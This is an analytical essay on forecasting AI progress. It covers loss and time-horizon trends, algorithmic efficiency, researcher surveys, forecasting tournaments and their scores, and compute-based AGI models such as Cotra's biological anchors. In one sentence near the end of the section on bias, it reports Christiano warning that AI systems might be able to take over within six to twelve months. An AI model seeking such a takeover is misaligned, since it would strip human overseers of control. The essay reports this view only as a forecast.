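Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

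However, the old rate is an odd baseline. It amounts to a fall of roughly 0.08 from 2022 to early 2026, and GPT-4 had achieved about that much over GPT-3.5 within a year. OpenAI's later models must therefore have improved rather little on this measure until 2026. The recent fall is at most about twice as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the results of two years' research together in March 2026. It could then quickly use the extra compute it had accumulated. If so, the steep line shows one company catching up, and it should flatten once OpenAI has used its backlog of ideas and chips. gw does not claim to have proved this, but presents it as the explanation that others need to rule out. Too few models lie on the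 steep line so far to tell whether gw is right.

More data may help, and in December Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it omits reinforcement learning. The omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

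Two broader indices of AI capability don't show the 2026 break seen in loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody confirms this, forecasters have to choose between conflicting measures of whether progress recently sped up.

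### The change of pace in 2024

Several measures show an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI used a method much like chess ratings, estimating a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model so that the gap between the two predicts the chance of a correct answer. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale.

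The researchers compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking its predictions against later results. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than two lines, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not establish an exact rate.

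WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, which may be too short to reveal a change.

Industry averages can also hide differences between companies. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the speed-up that year came from OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals. Anthropic's models roughly doubled their pace only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the pace at the frontier did not double twice. One explanation is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI's help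 with research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can introduce a new training method only once, while help from AI may keep growing.

### Can anyone extrapolate a trend that changes slope?

Extrapolating the seven-month trend predicted time horizons better than assuming no change. An early 2025 forecast that horizons would stay at about an hour would have been wrong by a factor of 27 by November 2026, while the trend was wrong by a factor of two to three and a half. Forecasts of a sudden leap were also wrong at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

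Still, nothing in the data up to 2023 indicated that reasoning models would arrive and make the trend line steeper. Critics of forecasting have this kind of event in mind, and it happened within six years of the start of the record. A forecaster who treats the new slope as permanent assumes that no comparable surprise will slow progress.

Progress in AI capability might slow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute used in training. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of that compute, so companies could increase it many times over without much larger budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. But AI may also speed up AI research, so the pace could change in either direction.

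Errors in the slope matter more in longer forecasts. Over four years, doubling every 207 days multiplies a horizon by about 130, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10,000. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that level around September 2027 at the recent 3.6-month rate and in May 2028 at the old 207-day rate. Twenty months of new data thus brought the estimate forward by one to two years, about the width of the 80 per cent range that Kwa and colleagues had calculated from the noise in their data.

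On this evidence, a measured trend can predict AI capability a year or two ahead, to within perhaps a factor of three. That is much better than Popper's argument might lead one to expect, but a forecast of AGI in the 2030s depends on the trend continuing at the same rate for much longer than it has so far.

### Many small advances or a few large ones

How long the trend lasts depends partly on what causes it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate from Ho's group of a gain of about sixfold a year. If such gains come from many small improvements, they should continue steadily, because the variation among the improvements averages out.

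In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged Ho's estimate, which they calculated implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature contributed less than another tenfold, so the total gain they could explain was less than 100-fold.

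The researchers found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with compute, whereas many other innovations helped about equally at every size. After including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of it came from the transformer, and some came from Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and data.

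Suppose, for example, that a new design halves the compute a small training run needs, and that its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. For a run 1,000 times larger, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16. A company could adopt this design, invent nothing else for years, and buy 1,000 times as much compute. Its measured efficiency would still rise eightfold, which would look like steady algorithmic progress.

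If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the trend is smooth largely because budgets have grown smoothly, so it is weak evidence of how regularly researchers have ideas. The transformer was one idea, so the record would also contain too few large innovations to estimate how often they occur. Progress could continue as long as companies keep buying more compute, but forecasters would have less reason to think they can predict when the next innovation of that size will come.

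In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly documented training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44, which is slightly less than a doubling in efficiency each year. At the threefold yearly rate that forecasters often use, the gain over six years would have been more than 700-fold.

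The result supports one claim by Gundlach and colleagues, that progress at small scale has been much slower than the usual estimates. But the largest of these runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot measure. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They point out that companies cannot keep refining a fixed stock of text forever. The trend could stall if AI-generated text is a poor substitute, although they have no particular reason to expect that.

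A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible has produced both gradual and sudden progress. From the beginning of 2025, dozens of changes cut the record from 214 seconds to 39.9, a factor of 5.4. Of the first 29 changes, 25 each saved less than 3 per cent of the time. Then in October 2026 a single entrant cut the record to 6.7 seconds, a factor of 6, by giving the model hints about which words tend to follow a short phrase. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg 2026) describes the method, which may not help large models. Extrapolating from the small savings would have predicted the record well for almost two years, but would have missed this advance, which cut the time by a larger factor than all the earlier changes combined.

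### What the tests leave out

Tests become less useful as models improve. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and researchers have found test questions in models' training data, which raises scores without improving ability. METR's tests are reaching their ceiling too. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on only a few failures. In early 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent rate of progress, a horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the low end of that range to the high end.

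Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. In METR's January revision, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. The data are therefore weakest for the long tasks, which matter most to forecasts of AGI.

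Estimates from short records also depend a lot on the analyst's choices. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days, while ryan_greenblatt estimated about 185 days. Over three years, that difference would change the forecast by a factor of more than three.

A time horizon also depends on whom the models are compared with. METR's testers were skilled but did not know the projects they worked on. In a small trial on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models performed as the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied generally, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by an experienced employee.

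Most of the tasks also involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas, but the time horizons themselves differed widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. AGI as defined here must be able to do most of that work, so its date depends more on how quickly AI improves in its weaker areas than on its best programming scores.

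Scoring introduces a further bias. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, because these are easy to repeat thousands of times, and developers prefer the same tasks for reinforcement learning. The abilities that researchers measure best are therefore also the ones developers can most easily improve. Epoch AI gives this as a reason why the speed-up it found may not extend beyond programming and mathematics.

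METR tried to get around this in its November report by including tasks that need judgement. Models were improving on these too, but from a lower level. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program. Forecasters who expect AI to find its own missing breakthroughs need a trend for that ability, and nobody has one yet.

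Even a perfectly measured trend would leave open which level counts as AGI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a time horizon of one month, arguing that a system better than most experts who are given a month could found companies and make new scientific discoveries. But his proposal covers all kinds of mental work, while METR's figure covers software. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, since there might be no task too long for it. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so a trend with a constant doubling time could not give a date for AGI under that definition.

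## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

A forecaster can get the recent pace of progress from METR's measurements, but must judge whether that pace will last and what level of ability counts as AGI. People have published such judgements since 1950, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to score their accuracy.

### The early record

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would have about a 30 per cent chance of passing for a person in a short conversation. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the Dartmouth prediction and four other famous ones. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and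 that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample, a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. It reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 95, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, which is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant for most people to be proved wrong during their careers. The data did not support a rival theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death.

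Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others who had made several predictions therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

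| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ, and people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two reasons why published dates tend to be too early: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. A 1970s poll supports this. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked dozens of computer scientists when machines would reach human level, and most thought it would take more than about forty years. Armstrong and Sotala count that whole poll as one prediction in their data, the same as a single remark by an enthusiast.

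Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed gave much the same waiting times as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failed predictions were bound to be mostly those with short waiting times. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reduces the bias toward optimists because it also reaches researchers who would never publish a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. It used the older definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet.

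AI Impacts has used the stricter definition since 2016. Respondents that year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2060, and a new group gave almost the same answer in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, whose answer was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The stability before 2022 may have been partly luck. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave 2060, close to the earlier result. But the researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076.

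The wording of the question affected forecasts much more than the year of the survey did. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second group's answers put the chance of this at 50% by 2116. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post, points out that AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

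Their answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The respondents put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including time for economic deployment, but AI Impacts had told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. A more likely explanation is that respondents who were asked about full automation had first considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and this may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

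At least one of the two dates must be wrong by decades, even as a summary of what researchers believe. But the forecast for full automation also moved earlier between the surveys, from 2164 to 2116, so both groups of respondents revised in the same direction. The surveys are better evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened than that AI will reach either milestone in a particular year.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recommends reporting a range instead of a median. His range runs from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. It doesn't match the HLMI median of 2047, because the result depends on how an analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves.

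AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes them in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Over roughly the same period, METR's longest time horizon grew from under an hour to about a day, so the opinions were already old when they were published. However, the delay means readers can already check some of the answers.

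### Tournaments with questions that resolve

The organiser of a forecasting tournament writes questions that can be settled by a fixed date and then scores the forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first tournaments on AI benchmarks in 2021 and reviewed it in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In 2021 the best model scored about 7 per cent on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 50 per cent in 2025, but a Google model reached 50 per cent by June 2022. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they predicted 57 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent. But they overestimated how quickly image-recognition models would become resistant to deliberate tampering.

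The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and some superforecasters, people with a proven record on mostly geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. For four results in AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

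| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models led to all four results, so they were not independent. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but those would be the chances of seeing all four results only if they were independent. The results are closer to one large surprise measured four times, which is much weaker evidence that a forecaster is usually wrong than four separate surprises would be.

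Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy on questions from across the tournament. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. So although both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, they were not generally pessimistic about technology.

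Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, forecasters who claim to predict better than trend extrapolation should have to demonstrate it.

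In 2021, two well-known writers on AI risk estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly continuously, put it at about 8 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, put it at 16 per cent or higher. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one on this evidence. That shift is modest, because both thought the event unlikely. The result is also weak evidence for sudden jumps, since a Google DeepMind system had come within a point of gold the year before.

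### Forecasts made since 2025

Early in 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the 421 people who took part:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
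| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

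The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These forecasters did much better than Steinhardt's had in 2021. They had to look only a year ahead and could extrapolate from a run of recent results. They were also unusually bullish (half expected HLMI by 2030), but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure they received was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a current figure would have given a forecast of at most $19 billion, assuming revenue grew two to three times a year, as many of them did.

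*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and fourteen months later he compared his own and other people's forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred.

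Todd forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 per cent for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. His other three formal forecasts are within the ranges he gave or may end up there, though his median for revenue may prove too high.

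His review is useful but informal. He chose which forecasts to discuss, several were still unresolved when he wrote, and it focuses heavily on mathematics and programming. But later panel results agree with it. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80 per cent success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

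### Mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics, where outcomes are easiest to check. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had separated two routes to AI, "grind", which takes steady work and money and which project managers can estimate fairly well, and "insight", which takes new ideas. They used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, to show how hard it is to predict when an insight will come. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem, and they took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close.

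Lindy's law would have supported their view. The Riemann Hypothesis was 153 years old in 2012, so by this rule the chance of a proof within 14 years was 14/(14 + 153), or about 8 per cent. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

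The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of that rank was about 2054. Alpöge released his proof less than two years after the survey. A forecaster with that median who thought the event equally likely in every year would have given it about a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026.

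In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Todd wrote in October that nobody had formally validated the result yet and that doing so could take several years. The forecasting question doesn't depend on this result, because the Lean community has certified the Riemann proof. Todd also notes that AI had solved hundreds of other significant open problems by October.

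| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score in June 2022 | 13%, Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 50% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40%, AI Digest readers, early 2025 | 41% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32%, Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September |
| AI solves a Millennium Problem | Even odds by about 2054, AI researchers, December 2024 | 2026 |
| AI solves one or substantially helps | 60% by 2040, LEAP experts, 2025 | 2026 |
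| AI solves a Millennium Problem by December 2027 | 7%, Todd, 2025 | 2026 |

The median LEAP expert gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 per cent. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success could be luck, since many people make public forecasts and nobody has scored his other predictions in the same way.

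Todd says his forecast was wrong partly because he had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems that have known answers and finding something new. The gap turned out to be small. Many people who doubt that AGI is near make the same assumption about research in general.

He had also misread the scale. Near the bottom of a test, going from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as going from 10 to 20. One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) instead of the percentage. The best score was 24 per cent at the end of 2024, or odds of 0.32, and 40 per cent a year later, or odds of 0.67, so the odds had roughly doubled. A similar rise in 2026 would give about 58 per cent. But the 24 per cent came from OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, and a few weeks earlier the best score had been 2 per cent. From that starting point the odds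 had risen 33-fold, and another such rise would give 96 per cent. The second forecast was nearly right, but a forecaster at the time had no obvious reason to prefer it.

Hardly anyone foresaw when an insight of this size would come in mathematics, as critics of forecasting would expect. But those critics usually infer that such insights are far off, and here that inference was wrong. Mathematics may also be a favourable case for AI. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was clearly stated and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody can state the insights that AGI may need. Computers can also check proofs, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, but there is no comparable way to check a decision about which research programme to fund.

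### Forecasts that were too fast, and forecasts that held

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton was thinking of one task, reading scans, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Deep learning could therefore have become better at reading scans, as he predicted, without replacing radiologists. The survey respondents who gave such different dates for tasks and occupations may have had this difference in mind, although the wording of the questions did not allow for it.

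Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. By September he could point to teams at Anthropic where AI was writing 90 per cent of the code, but this was not true of the software industry as a whole. Todd's rule is to assume that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

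Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates, which attract investors and staff. That is a reason to discount their forecasts, but they also see unreleased models months before anyone else. The record suggests that discounting their forecasts modestly would have been better than ignoring them.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd, they were right. These forecasts deserve less credit than a correct forecast about FrontierMath, because "no change" is usually a good forecast for the size of an economy. Still, their accuracy shows that fast progress on tests has not quickly produced large economic effects, and that this was predictable. The AI Digest readers greatly overestimated how much public concern about technology would rise and greatly underestimated how much the companies would earn.

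### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose that two forecasters each predict the dates of many events. The first is always five years too late. The second is five years too late half the time and five years too early the other half. Their average squared error is the same, 25, but it has different sources. In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance

where the bias is the average error and the variance measures how much the errors scatter around it. The first forecaster has a bias of five years and no variance. Anyone who notices can subtract five years and get every date right. The second has no bias, and no adjustment will help.

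Forecasts of AI capability since 2021 have tended to err in the same direction. Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP involved different people and periods, but the forecasts in all three were too low on language and mathematics. This pattern is more useful to future forecasters than scattered errors would be, because it suggests which way to adjust new forecasts.

However, many forecasts can miss in the same direction because of a single uncertainty about the trend, so it is easy to overcount the separate mistakes. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to its old rate, so he often forecast something in between. That is a sensible response to two equally likely possibilities, but the faster trend continued and all of those forecasts were too low. If progress had slowed, they would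 all have been too high.

Revisions offer another test for bias. A forecaster who knows she will give an earlier date next year has reason to give it today, so her future revisions should be as likely to go one way as the other. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved toward earlier dates in recent years, although individuals sometimes moved theirs later. In November 2026, after METR reported faster progress, several forecasters again shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their date for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who five years earlier had given AI an 8 per cent chance of Olympiad gold, warned that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Repeated moves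 in one direction suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly, though a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

The direction of the bias has also changed before. Forecasts published in the 1950s and 1960s predicted human-level AI too early, and correcting for that error would have meant predicting later dates. That correction would have made the forecasts of 2022 even less accurate. Today's correction, toward earlier dates, is based on about five years of evidence, most of it from language models, and could fail once progress depends on something else.

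### From short-term scores to AGI

If the forecasters who predicted benchmark results well also agreed on when AGI will arrive, outsiders would have a good reason to adopt their date. Using the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link between short-term accuracy and views about existential risk in 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that there is no link, because few questions had resolved and participants were too similar in accuracy for a small link to show up. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations.

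Epoch AI found much the same with dates. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, who did very slightly better. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what matters, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle the disagreement. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, as an example.

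Psychologists who study expertise would expect this. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which experts tend to judge well, and the most important is quick feedback on earlier guesses. A panel that forecasts benchmarks every month gets that feedback, but nobody forecasting AGI does. The best a forecaster can do is divide the AGI question into parts whose outcomes can be checked and practise on those.

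LEAP's median forecast for AGI is still decades away. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. A news report that gives 2050 as the expected date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5/0.8).

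The question also concerns what panelists will say, as did a similarly worded one in LEAP's first results. *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that this misreported the question, because experts had forecast how panelists would judge the matter. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of panelists to call it rapid.

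A reader might try to correct LEAP's 2050 date for AGI using its record on benchmarks. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 97 per cent on FrontierMath for 2030, and models reached 94 per cent in about a quarter of that time. A quarter of the 24 years from spring 2026 to 2050 is six years, which would put AGI in 2032. The reader could also take Hassabis's forecast of two to three years and apply Todd's rule for company leaders, which multiplies their forecasts by one to three. That gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to 2035.

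Both corrections assume that people misjudge AGI in the way they misjudged tests, so the overlap is not confirmation. FrontierMath has a fixed set of problems and a known maximum score, whereas most disagreement about AGI is over what remains to be done. A forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and also underestimate how much more AGI requires than high benchmark scores. The correction also uses one of Todd's worst misses. The AI Digest readers' forecast for the same test was almost exactly right and would imply no correction.

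More direct evidence will come when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

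## Models that compute a date for AGI

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI from quantities that they estimate separately. Such a model usually works in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold, meaning the amount of compute or the level of some ability at which AGI would arrive.
2. Project the inputs, such as how much companies will spend on chips and how much calculation each dollar will buy.
3. Add a rule for algorithmic progress, which makes each unit of compute count for more every year.
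4. Find the year in which the projection reaches the threshold. To get a probability distribution, repeat the calculation with many different values for the uncertain quantities.

In the simplest case, AGI needs *R* times today's effective compute, which grows by a factor of *G* each year. The wait in years is then

log *R* / log *G*

If *R* is a million and *G* is 10, the wait is six years. The arithmetic is simple, so critics mostly dispute the values of *R* and *G*.

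### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She asked how many calculations would be enough to train transformative AI, and based her guesses, or anchors, on biology. For comparison, developers had used about 10^23 calculations to train GPT-3, the leading language model at the time.

For her central anchors, she assumed that the AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. The amount of computation needed to train it then depended on whether it had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed throughout evolution. She counted only nematodes (tiny worms) because other animals would add too little to matter. She then weighted the anchors and projected spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress, which gave a median date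 of 2053.

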